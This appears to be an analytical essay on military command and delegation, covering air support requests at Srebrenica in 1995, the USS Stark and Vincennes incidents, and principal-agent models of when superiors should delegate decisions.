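Accounts differ on how much Janvier could decide alone. FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone* quotes the writer Florence Hartmann, who says that only the UN's political leaders could authorise air strikes from late May until late July. On 9 July, however, Akashi delegated his power over close air support to Janvier, though Akashi still signed the approval himself two days later.

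### Orders after the hostage crisis

NATO aircraft bombed a Serb ammunition depot on 25 and 26 May 1995. The Serbs responded by seizing peacekeepers, and by the second afternoon they had captured or trapped more than 400 UN personnel. They handcuffed some to likely targets. On 27 May Akashi reported that he had told Smith to put the security of UN personnel ahead of the mandate for the time being. Smith passed this on to his subordinates. Janvier added that UNPROFOR must avoid any action that could lead to confrontation or the use of air power.

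The Serbs released the last hostages on 18 June, but the guidance still shaped decisions in July. SENSE, an agency that covered the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, reported Nicolai's testimony that peacekeepers had instructions to withdraw from posts that came under attack. Smith had objected to the new caution on 9 June, telling Janvier and Akashi that unless UNPROFOR was prepared to fight, the Serbs would always stare it down.

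The Dutch battalion, Dutchbat, had about 600 people in the enclave, of whom roughly 300 were infantry. By late June it was about 150 people short, because the Serbs would not let soldiers return from leave. The Serbs had cut off its fuel in February, so the soldiers patrolled on foot. About seven soldiers manned each observation post, which the battalion had built for watching, not fighting. The Serbs had 1,000 to 2,000 well-equipped troops around the enclave, with tanks and artillery.

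Dutchbat's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Thom Karremans, had orders to deter attacks but to put his soldiers' safety first. Such a force can hardly deter anyone, because an attacker can make it leave by endangering it. The mandate still had some effect, but to the Bosniacs' disadvantage. On 6 July they asked for their weapons back. Karremans refused, with the support of a superior who later explained that defending the enclave was UNPROFOR's responsibility, not the Bosniacs'. The weapons would probably not have changed the outcome, but UNPROFOR was claiming a duty that its own orders ranked below its soldiers' safety.

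### The requests of 6 to 11 July

The United Nations report allows the following reconstruction, in local time.

| When | Request and recipient | Answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July, 13:00–14:00 | Karremans asks Tuzla for aircraft after a tank fires on observation post Foxtrot; Tuzla approves and passes the request to Sarajevo | Nicolai discourages it, and senior officers in Zagreb apparently agree | The Serbs stop firing later that afternoon |
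| 7 July, evening | Karremans sends Tuzla a general appeal for help by "ground and air" | None on record | The appeal apparently never reaches Zagreb's leaders |
| 8 July, early afternoon | Karremans asks Nicolai directly during a new attack on Foxtrot | Nicolai prefers to withdraw the crew | Serb soldiers enter the post at 14:26 |
| 9 July, about 18:00 | Sarajevo sends Zagreb a written request with a list of targets | Janvier and Akashi keep it as a standing request | Akashi signs it about 42 hours later |
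| 10 July, morning | Dutchbat may have asked after the Serbs fired on its vehicles | No written record; several key officers recall no request | No aircraft attack |
| 10 July, about 19:00 | Karremans asks Tuzla; Tuzla and Sarajevo approve, and the request goes to Zagreb | Janvier decides to wait for daylight | The Serbs fall back at 19:35 |
| 11 July, 07:45 | Dutchbat asks Tuzla | An officer in Tuzla recalls confirming at 08:39 that Sarajevo had the request; staff in Sarajevo do not remember it | No answer |
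| 11 July, before 10:00 | Dutchbat asks Tuzla again | The request reaches Sarajevo at about 10:00 and Zagreb at about 11:00; Akashi approves at 12:17 | Two aircraft drop two bombs at about 14:40 |

Other counts are higher. Joris Voorhoeve, the Dutch defence minister at the time, spoke of nine requests, according to DutchNews.nl's *US, Britain, France must explain Srebrenica airstrike cancellation* (2015). The Irish Times' *Dutch still furious with 'great powers' about Srebrenica* gives ten requests in five days. Annan's investigators found that officers had turned down at least three requests and possibly five. Some of the difference may come from counting each call and resubmitted form as a separate request.

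### The blocking positions

By the evening of 9 July the Serbs were a kilometre from the town and held 30 Dutch soldiers. Janvier and Akashi ordered Dutchbat to set up a "blocking position" to the south. Janvier expected the soldiers to fire back if the Serbs attacked, and to receive close air support. The UN warned the Serbs in writing that NATO aircraft would attack them if they attacked the position. The warning may have suggested that the Serbs could safely go round the position and attack the Bosniacs.

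Karremans later said he had strong reservations, because the position could not stop a determined assault. His B Company had about 50 soldiers and six armoured personnel carriers to cover four approaches. The company commander told his men to respond to an attack by firing warning shots around the targets, and to fight the Serbs directly only if they kept coming. Janvier had expected the force to fire back when attacked, but the soldiers' orders required warning shots first.

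On the morning of 10 July an explosion drove one of the carriers off the road. The crew blamed a Bosniac hand grenade. A second vehicle then came under fire, and by 13:00 the company's deputy commander had concluded that a Serb tank was responsible for both attacks. This correction did not reach the Security Council in time, and the Council was told that Bosniacs had fired on the Dutch. That evening Serb infantry appeared on a ridge above the town. The Dutch fired flares and then machine guns over their heads for about an hour, until the Serbs withdrew. Dutchbat never fired directly at the attackers during the six days.

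### Air strikes or close air support

Around midnight, Karremans told the town's Bosniac leaders that NATO would carry out massive air strikes at 06:00 if the Serbs had not withdrawn. He advised their fighters to keep away from the front line. At about 04:00, the UN headquarters in Tuzla told Dutchbat that NATO had 40 targets and that aircraft would be overhead at 06:50. The Dutch went to their bunkers. But the UN headquarters in Zagreb and Sarajevo had only arranged for aircraft to be available for close air support, and were waiting for word of another Serb attack. Tuzla and Srebrenica had exchanged these instructions by telephone, and nobody kept an official record. Voorhoeve later said that UN officials had promised 40 aircraft, so somebody may have confused aircraft with targets.

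United Nations investigators found that the form Dutchbat used to request air support that morning made no difference to the decision in Zagreb, because Janvier and Akashi signed the standing request of 9 July. Janvier and Akashi were waiting for updated targets and word of a new attack, which Dutchbat could have given them by telephone. The best-known explanation for the delay is still that Dutchbat used the wrong form, which the Irish Times attributes to NATO. The investigators heard conflicting stories about a delay of some 30 minutes in Tuzla, where either a staff officer had found the request incomplete or on the wrong form, or the fax line was down.

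The misunderstanding about air strikes probably caused a longer delay than the form did. NATO aircraft had been in the air since 06:00, but by about 10:00 they needed to refuel in Italy, and Nicolai agreed because the Serbs had not resumed their attack. The attack resumed at about 11:00. The aircraft could not return until about 14:00, and a witness saw a Serb flag over a bakery in the town at 14:07.

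After the two bombs fell, the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners and shell the crowds of refugees. Voorhoeve telephoned Akashi and asked him to stop the air attack, and Akashi did. Akashi defended the decision by telling Reuters (1995) that the safety of the troops was paramount. He was applying the order of priorities he had set in May.

### The killings and the Dutch courts

More than 20,000 people fled to Dutchbat's main base at Potočari, north of the town. The Dutch let in 4,000 to 5,000 and left the rest outside. That evening, Sarajevo ordered Dutchbat to take all reasonable measures to protect refugees and to keep its weapons. The battalion's officers judged that they could no longer carry out these orders. Most men of military age had already set out through the woods towards Tuzla. At Potočari, the Serbs separated the women from the men and boys, whom they took away in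 buses to kill, according to *Dutch court cuts state's liability for Srebrenica deaths*. The Yugoslavia tribunal ruled that the massacre was genocide.

Relatives of the dead sued the Dutch state. In 2013 the Supreme Court held it liable for the deaths of three men. Amnesty International's *Netherlands* called this the first ruling to hold a government liable for the conduct of its troops under a UN mandate. A larger case involved about 350 men who were inside the base until Dutchbat made them leave on 13 July. In *The Netherlands partially liable for losses of Mothers of Srebrenica* (2017), the Hague Court of Appeal announced that the state must pay 30 per cent of their relatives' losses because Dutchbat had deprived the men of a chance of survival.

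The Supreme Court cut the Dutch state's share of liability to 10 per cent on 19 July 2019 (*Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case*, 2019). This was its estimate of the men's chance of escaping the Serbs if the Dutch had let them stay, which it called "small but not negligible" (DutchNews.nl, 2019). The judges did not hold the state liable for failing to defend the enclave. Dutchbat's acts counted legally as the UN's until the evacuation began on 12 July 1995 (Europe Diplomatic Magazine). The rulings therefore do not settle who was to blame for the handling of the air support requests.

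### How much the approval chain mattered

Senior officials remained uninformed because air support requests had to pass through a chain of headquarters. Officers in Sarajevo discouraged the requests of 6 and 8 July, so on 9 July an aide could truthfully tell Akashi that Zagreb had received none. Akashi, Janvier and Smith met the secretary-general in Geneva on 8 July, and nobody mentioned the attack. If officers in Sarajevo had had to forward every request they turned down, with their reasons, Janvier would at least have known that Dutchbat kept asking for air support.

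The dual key did less harm than is commonly believed. The UN investigators record no refusal by NATO that week, and the long delays came before the UN had given its own approval. Fewer headquarters would not necessarily have led to a different decision. Nicolai turned down the early requests because he believed they did not meet Janvier's criteria, which allowed air power only as a last resort. When a request reached Janvier on the evening of 10 July, he put it off, although aircraft were available. Karremans had doubts too. On 9 July he reported that close air support was "not feasible" because Serb artillery to the north would retaliate, and the next night he wanted it ready for the morning but not used at once.

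The refusals of 6 and 8 July probably mattered most. The Serbs had not yet captured any Dutch soldiers in this attack when Karremans made those requests, so they had less to threaten him with. They also seem to have wanted only part of the enclave at first. YU Historija dates the order authorising the capture of the town to 9 July, and Serb officials later told the UN that they kept advancing because UNPROFOR seemed unwilling or unable to stop them. An air attack on the tanks at Foxtrot might have changed their minds, but it might also have led them to seize peacekeepers sooner, as they had in May.

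Dutchbat was too weak to hold the town without aircraft. Annan thought events might have gone differently if Dutchbat had fought, but pointed out that its 150 or so lightly armed combat troops faced some 2,000 Serbs. More troops, or troops in positions they could defend, would have given Janvier an option besides bombing or doing nothing.

Annan attributed the reluctance to bomb to fears of entering the war, losing control of events, disrupting aid and provoking reprisals. Many governments that had supplied troops also regarded the troops' safety as fundamental. Some people suspected a secret bargain, but Annan's investigators found no evidence that Janvier had agreed to withhold air power in exchange for the hostages' release. NIOD returned to the question in *De val van Srebrenica* (2016). According to the Dutch peace organisation PAX, NIOD found no secret agreement among France, Britain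 and the United States to withhold air support systematically, though those governments have not released all their documents.

In August and September 1995 NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs heavily, and Annan credited the campaign with helping to end the war. By then the UN had changed who could authorise air strikes, governments had become willing to use them, and fewer peacekeepers were exposed to capture. Because all three changed within weeks, the later campaign cannot show how much a shorter approval chain would have achieved in July.

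## Self-defence under time pressure: USS Stark, 1987, and USS Vincennes, 1988

A US Navy captain in the Persian Gulf in the late 1980s needed nobody's approval to defend his ship, whereas requests for aircraft at Srebrenica waited for hours at one headquarters after another. But the captain might have only minutes to decide whether an aircraft was attacking. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark did not fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of the crew. The Navy then stressed to its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

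### The Stark

Iraq and Iran had been at war since 1980, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. The Americans treated Iraq almost as an ally. According to an essay from the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 missions against shipping in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, but neither side had attacked an American warship.

On the evening of 17 May 1987 an American radar plane told the Stark about an Iraqi Mirage some 200 nautical miles away. At 21:02 the Mirage's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute later a radar operator asked Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, who was in charge of the combat information centre, for permission to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait." At 21:05 the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the centre noticed. It fired one Exocet missile at 21:07 and another about a minute later.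 The Stark sent its first warning at 21:08, and the first missile hit at 21:09.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the investigation, and the US Navy (2018) later released a censored copy of his report. He found that the watch had expected the Mirage to pass harmlessly and had organised to collect data for a routine report on the sighting. Two weapons posts were empty, and the captain, Glenn Brindel, was in his cabin. The ship never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

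Sharp concluded that the rules of engagement had allowed the Stark to warn the aircraft and then, if necessary, to defend itself before being hit. But the Naval Institute essay points out that being allowed to do something is different from being expected to do it. Commanders in the Gulf had worried mainly about mines and "political incidents", such as shooting down a friendly Iraqi plane.

The Iraqi pilot made the opposite mistake. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he felt sure his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq treated every vessel as hostile. According to American tracking data, the Stark was 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone.

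Three days earlier, another Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. The ship's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship. The Stark's crew could have taken the same steps without deciding whether the Mirage approaching them was hostile, so a lower threshold for firing was not the only remedy.

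### The revised rules

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes incident and his superiors' comments. One of them, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the rules of engagement revised after the attack on the Stark clarified captains' authority to act on hostile intent. The revised rules emphasised that captains did not have to be shot at before responding, and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and people.

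Sharp had found that captains already had this authority. A fuller text of the inquiry released by the US Department of Defense quotes an operation order to ships in the Gulf, apparently issued before the attack on the Stark: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The revision therefore seems to have changed what captains believed their superiors wanted more than what the rules permitted. Brindel's treatment also showed captains what their superiors wanted. Sharp recommended a court-martial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*. The Navy eventually let Brindel and Moncrief resign instead, the paper reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

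By July 1988 a captain in the Gulf had these instructions about aircraft:

- Label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". (Crowe's version of the label was "unidentified assumed hostile".)
- Identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and firing, unless it commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent.
- If it ignores radio warnings, try other signals, such as locking on with a missile radar, firing flares or firing warning shots.
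- Treat a suicide attack as the most serious threat, and expect it from a craft that seems to be behaving normally until the last moment.

The exception to the second instruction removed the duty to identify an aircraft in the cases where a mistake would be fatal. The last instruction made it hard for the crew of an innocent aircraft to show they were harmless, since captains should also expect a suicide attacker to behave normally.

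### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The cruiser Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced radar and missile system. On the morning of 3 July 1988, small boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. The crew of the Vincennes's helicopter reported at 06:15 GMT that one of the boats had fired on them. Captain Will Rogers took the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery towards the boats at high speed. Two boats turned towards the American ships, and Rogers asked for permission to shoot. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the US force in the Gulf, had him check that the boats were not leaving. Rogers's crew reported that the boats were approaching, and the Vincennes opened fire at 06:43.

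Iran Air Flight 655 took off four minutes later from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. It was a regular flight to Dubai, running 27 minutes late. The middle column below comes from the ship's recordings.

| Time (GMT) | Aircraft's distance and height | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 feet | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
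| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First warning on the military distress frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | First warning on the civilian distress frequency; an operator reports a possible F-14 fighter; one of the two main guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air warfare officer tells Admiral Less that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; Less agrees, but says to warn it first |
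| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Warnings continue; when the aircraft reaches 20 miles, Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Another frigate, USS Sides, sends a warning; an operator on the Vincennes starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05; two missiles hit the airliner at 06:54:43 |

The mistaken report of an F-14 probably began with a cursor left in the wrong place. The ship could interrogate an aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies with a code. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his equipment stayed set to receive signals from the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. Fogarty concluded that it had picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals further than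 normal. The airliner sent only its civilian code throughout the flight.

The crew had reasons to believe the report. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas the week before, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. A sailor also checked the airline timetable. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that the sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the plane was late.

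Rogers was mostly watching the boats. When one gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other round, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. An officer behind him called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. He had told his best air warfare officer to handle the air picture and advise him.

Counts of the radio warnings range from nine to twelve. Many went out on the military frequency, although the force had told new ships in a briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer on it. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. Most of the warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and several addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "F-14". Airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect a radar lock.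 The crew could therefore infer little from the silence, because a busy airline pilot and an attacking fighter pilot might both have failed to reply.

Crowe put Rogers's decision time at less than five minutes. Fogarty measured three minutes and 40 seconds from the moment Rogers learned of the possible threat. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the real decision took less than a minute, once the aircraft was close to ten miles away.

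### The reports of a descending aircraft

In the last half-minute before Rogers fired, the tactical information coordinator reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. The air warfare officer had the same information but passed the report on without checking it. He testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

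Navy doctors who advised Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that the operator, once convinced he was watching an F-14 attack, may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also thought it possible that the operator had simply confused altitude with range, which was falling.

Rogers offered another explanation, that two aircraft had been confused because they shared a track number. The Vincennes had first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from the Sides. The system reused 4474 for an American naval aircraft more than 100 miles away. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, and was given accurate data on the naval aircraft, which was descending at 450 knots towards its carrier. In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared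 the crew's recollections with the recorded data and found support for Rogers. She concluded that stress mattered less than the failure to tell the two aircraft apart.

Fogarty ruled out the possibility that two aircraft shared the number 4131 on the data link between ships, but somebody could still have used the old number. That mistake would explain the high speed that some of the crew remembered, though it is harder to reconcile with the account of an operator who said he was following the airliner on his own screen. Either way, a glance at the altitude on a console would have raised doubts about the report.

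### Why the investigation excused the captain

Fogarty judged Rogers by the information Rogers had received. Rogers believed that an F-14 was diving towards his ship and ignoring warnings while Iranian boats were attacking. He had let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark without firing. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently and within the ROE, and recommended neither punishment nor any change to the rules. But he added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his ship's own system.

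Crowe went further and argued that the crew's errors had not been critical. He said that the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy without the F-14 report, and that an attacker could send a civilian code, fly in an airline corridor, or strike from 13,000 feet. He blamed Iran most, for starting the gunfight and then letting an airliner fly into it. Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, agreed that the mistakes did not seem decisive even when taken together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

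Crist disagreed in part. He thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" and sent the air warfare officer a private letter of censure for not checking it. Carlucci had the letter withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

Crowe's argument helps Rogers but counts against the rules. If accurate reports would have led to the same decision, a captain following the rules could have shot down any Iranian airliner that took off late, missed the radio calls and flew towards an American ship during a fight. That would have been a strong reason to change the rules. But if better information would have saved the plane, as Fogarty thought possible, the crew's mistakes mattered more than Crowe allowed.

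### The critics' case

The critics could cite the ship's own recordings, which showed the plane climbing steadily, sending a civilian code and flying inside a 20-mile-wide airway. The plane was a little over three miles from the centre line, which Rogers thought unusual for an airliner.

The Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. The ship's captain, Commander David Carlson, also heard that it was an F-14. He had his missile radar pointed at it and got no reaction. The plane was climbing and emitted no fighter radar signals, so he turned his attention elsewhere. Cox says Carlson took it for an airliner, while Fogarty's report says only that he judged it no threat. One of his reasons, that it would pass his own ship at a distance, did not apply to the Vincennes. Two of his sailors recalled identifying it as a civilian flight and telling the officer in charge,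 who did not remember hearing them. Carlson assumed that the Vincennes's crew, with their better radar, knew more than he did, and he kept his assessment to himself.

Cox also says some officers thought Rogers's aggressiveness had got him "into a jam of his own making". Rogers had repeatedly asked Admiral Less for a more active role. That morning he took the Vincennes 50 miles from its assigned station, and a superior ordered it back. Then the boats fired a burst of ten rounds ahead of his helicopter, which Cox thinks was probably a warning. Rogers turned round again and followed the boats into Iranian territorial waters. Less did not know this when he let Rogers open fire.

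The ROE allowed ships to pursue an attacker into Iranian waters only while it still posed an imminent threat. Rogers could argue that the boats still posed one, because they had turned towards him. But the helicopter had left at high speed, and he could have stayed away. By going in, he put his ship in a gunfight under an airliner's route, which took up most of the attention he needed a few minutes later. The inquiry found that he acted reasonably in the last four minutes, but that does little to rebut criticism of his decision to go in.

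### Failing to fire and firing wrongly

A captain who has to decide whether to fire before he is sure can fail to fire on an attacker or fire on something harmless. To see how a rule affects both errors, suppose 1,000 unidentified aircraft approach warships and ten of the pilots mean to attack.

| Rule | Attackers stopped, out of 10 | Harmless aircraft shot down, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only on strong evidence | 5 | 1 |
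| Fire on weaker evidence | 9 | 20 |
| Fire only on strong evidence, with better information | 9 | 1 |

Switching from the first rule to the second stops four more attacks but means shooting down 19 more harmless planes. Because harmless aircraft are far more common than attackers, even a small rise in the false alarm rate leads to many more of them being shot down. Better information can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms.

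The right threshold for firing depends on the harm each error does. If *p* is the probability of an attack, firing does less expected harm when *p* × (harm of the attack) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (harm of shooting down a harmless aircraft). If the harms are the two death tolls, 37 and 290, and every life counts equally, a captain would need to be about 89 per cent sure of an attack before firing. This is a rough guide, because an attack could sink a cruiser and a harmless contact might be a fighter on patrol with two men aboard. But the Gulf rules made defending the ship the captain's primary responsibility, which encouraged him to fire on much weaker evidence.

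Fogarty listed the Stark among the main influences on Rogers's decision. This is good evidence that the earlier disaster made the later one more likely, but not that the revised wording of the rules caused it. Carlson served under the same rules and saw no need to fire. The day before the shootdown, USS Halsey had warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 without shooting. Other officers would also have learned from the two captains' treatment which error was safer for their careers. Brindel left the Navy, while Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

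Some precautions could have made the airliner safer without leaving the ship more exposed. Fogarty wanted warnings to quote the aircraft's transponder code, and he and Crowe wanted altitude shown on the large screens that Rogers was watching. Crowe also wanted the senior air warfare officers to confirm any important report that came in just before firing. But warnings could also endanger aircraft. In June 1988 a British Airways flight landing at Dubai obeyed an American frigate's order to turn and almost hit another airliner.

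### The speed of AI targeting

Congress considered a similar problem at a hearing on 16 September 2026, described in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control as AI does more to identify and recommend targets, leaving less time to intervene. Admiral Less's approval in 1988 had much the same weakness. He agreed to the attack within about a minute, from another ship and without a usable live data link, so he could not check whether the aircraft was an F-14 or whether it was descending. He added only an instruction to warn the aircraft first, which the Vincennes was already doing.

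## What the military cases share, and models of when to delegate

Admiral Less approved an attack within about a minute, while the Dutch at Srebrenica spent five days asking for aircraft. In both cases, asking a superior failed to prevent disaster, but for different reasons. The table compares ten failures, and its column on asking covers any request for authority, support or a changed order.

| Case | Form of instruction | Who held the key information | Time available | Did the subordinate ask? | What failed |
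|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spicheren, 1870 | Short directive with a joint aim | Moltke knew the plan; officers on the spot misjudged the French | Days before, hours during | No | Steinmetz spoiled an encirclement |
| The Marne, 1914 | General orders, then spoken instructions to Hentsch | Split between two armies; headquarters knew little | Hours | No | The armies had different aims, and nobody checked Hentsch's powers |
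| The Somme, 1 July 1916 | Detailed orders and a timetable | Rawlinson knew about the German guns; front-line officers saw the wire | Days before, minutes on the day | Rarely; Rawlinson refused Congreve | Too few guns for the length of trench; nobody at the front could stop the attack |
| Beirut, 1983 | Vague mission, two rules cards | Marines and European Command each knew only their own reading of the rules | Months to settle the rules, seconds to shoot | Only for the embassy guards | Sentries doubted their authority; poor barriers, crowded building |
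| Stark, 1987 | Rules allowing self-defence | The ship's crew | About seven minutes | No need | The watch expected no attack |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Rules stressing early self-defence | Crew whose screens showed the aircraft climbing | Under five minutes | Yes; Less agreed | False reports reached the captain unchecked |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Narrow mandate, unapproved draft rules | Dallaire knew the threat; New York knew the Council | Weeks for arms searches, hours on 7 April | Repeatedly | Refusals, unclear limits, a weak force |
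| Srebrenica, 1995 | Deter attacks, but put soldiers' safety first | Dutchbat | Hours to days | Repeatedly | Headquarters discouraged or delayed requests |
| Lebanon, 2006 | Abstract effects and changing orders | Field commanders knew the enemy; Halutz knew what he wanted | Hours to days | Adam objected; Halutz insisted | Commanders did not know or share the aim |
| Ganjgal, 2009 | Directive with a self-defence exception | Troops in the valley | Minutes | Repeatedly | Officers refused fire that the rules allowed |

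### Patterns and exceptions

Detailed orders, broad directives and rules of engagement (ROE) all appear in the table, so no form of instruction was safe in itself. In most cases, the decision depended on facts held by people in different places. The exceptions are the two ships, where all the facts the captains needed were on board but either did not reach them or reached them incorrectly.

Superiors and subordinates, or commanders of equal rank, disagreed about the aim on the Marne, on the Somme, in Beirut and in Lebanon. These disagreements caused problems whether the orders were loose or tight. Spicheren fits this pattern less well, because Moltke had said he wanted a combined action and Steinmetz still acted on his own.

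Officers in Rwanda, at Srebrenica and at Ganjgal asked repeatedly, and more requests would not have helped much. At Beirut, a single request would have cleared up what the airport sentries were allowed to do.

Unauthorised initiative also had mixed results. Commanders who marched toward the sound of fighting helped at Königgrätz, where Moltke wanted a battle, but did harm at Spicheren, where he did not.

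### What a list of failures cannot show

These cases are in the table because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often each style of command fails. Suppose an army runs 500 operations on commander's intent and 50 on detailed orders, and five of each end in disaster. A list of the disasters would contain equal numbers of both, but the failure rates would be 1 per cent for intent and 10 per cent for detailed orders.

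Knowing the true rates would not settle the matter either, because commanders choose detailed orders for river crossings and inexperienced troops, where things are likely to go badly anyway. Inquiries also follow deaths, so they seldom examine an officer who waits for orders and misses an opportunity, as Bonin did at Königgrätz. Armies' own manuals have the opposite bias.

Comparisons within a case are more useful. The Coontz's crew prepared to defend their ship against a Mirage three days before the Stark's crew failed to. Carlson, on the Sides, saw the same airliner as Rogers under the same rules and held his fire. Rawlinson's army succeeded with a tightly controlled attack on 14 July, two weeks after failing with another. None of these is a clean experiment (Carlson's ship was not in the aircraft's path, and Rawlinson had far more guns per yard the second time), but the two events in each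 pair have a good deal in common. Shattuck's test of intent statements does allow us to calculate a success rate, because he counted every decision, good or bad.

### A model of delegation

Economists have studied the same choice in firms and governments, where a "principal" delegates to an "agent". The American Interest's *Mission Orders and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2013) describes commander's intent as the principal's mandate to the agent. Bengt Holmström set out the basic problem in 1977. The agent knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different, and the principal must decide how much choice to allow the agent.

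In a small version of the model, θ is the right action, for example how far a battalion should advance on a scale from 0 to 1. The commander knows only that every value is equally likely. The subordinate knows θ but wants to advance *b* further than that, where *b* is the bias. If the battalion advances to *y*, the commander's loss is (*y* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

A commander who fixes the advance at *y* = 1/2 loses 1/12 on average, which is the variance of θ. A subordinate with full discretion always goes to θ + *b*, so the commander loses *b*² every time.

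The commander can also allow any advance up to a cap of 1 − *b*. While θ is below 1 − 2*b*, the cap has no effect and the loss is still *b*². Above that point, the subordinate stops at the cap, which is the average of the right actions in that range. The two ranges contribute *b*²(1 − 2*b*) and (2/3)*b*³ to the expected loss, for a total of *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ for any *b* up to 1/2. In *Relational Delegation* (2004), Alonso and Matouschek derive the same threshold of 1 − 2*b*.

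The commander can instead ask for a report and then decide, but a subordinate who wants to go further has a reason to exaggerate. With *b* = 0.2, the subordinate can credibly report only whether θ is above or below 0.1, and with *b* = 0.3 his report conveys no information.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, *y* = 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | *b*² | 0.040 | 0.090 |
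| Discretion capped at 1 − *b* | *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Subordinate reports, commander decides | 1/48 + *b*² at 0.2; 1/12 at 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.083 |

Full discretion beats the fixed rule only when *b* is below about 0.29. The cap beats both until *b* reaches 1/2, when the subordinate always wants to go at least as far as the cap and the cap becomes a fixed rule. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) give the general principle that the best cap is the action the principal would choose knowing only that the cap binds, and that a more biased agent should get a lower cap.

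The last row illustrates a 2002 result by Wouter Dessein. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) summarises it as showing that the principal does better by delegating fully than by listening to the agent and then deciding, provided the agent's bias is known and not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

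Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested a related choice in a laboratory. A manager either chose one of three projects or let a better-informed worker choose, and could ban some projects when delegating. The manager and worker wanted the same project in three situations and opposite ones in a fourth. In theory, the manager should leave all three projects open if the chance of agreement is above 70 per cent, ban the most harmful one between about 52 and 70 per cent, and allow only one below that. Managers who delegated tightened the restrictions as interests diverged. But managers often kept the decision, and workers' messages were more informative than expected under simpler versions of the theory, because workers mostly lied only when interests conflicted.

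The cap is not always best. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example with a bias of 0.1 in which the right action is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. Permitting only those two actions gives the principal the right result every time, which no cap can do. Alonso and Matouschek find that if small actions are right much more often than large ones, the principal may do best to ignore the agent and fix the action. An army also writes one card for thousands of soldiers whose judgement it cannot assess individually. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* provides some support for this, finding that a single cap for everyone is optimal if the principal is sufficiently averse to large losses.

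### Who really decides

This model assumes that the subordinate already knows θ, but in practice somebody has to find it out. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who has investigated imposes her own choice; otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate proposes. If she investigates 80 per cent of the time, his own investigation can affect the decision at most 20 per cent of the time, so he has little reason to investigate. Delegation makes him work harder, but she loses control. The Prussian order of 1858, which warned generals against interfering too early, rested on much the same reasoning.

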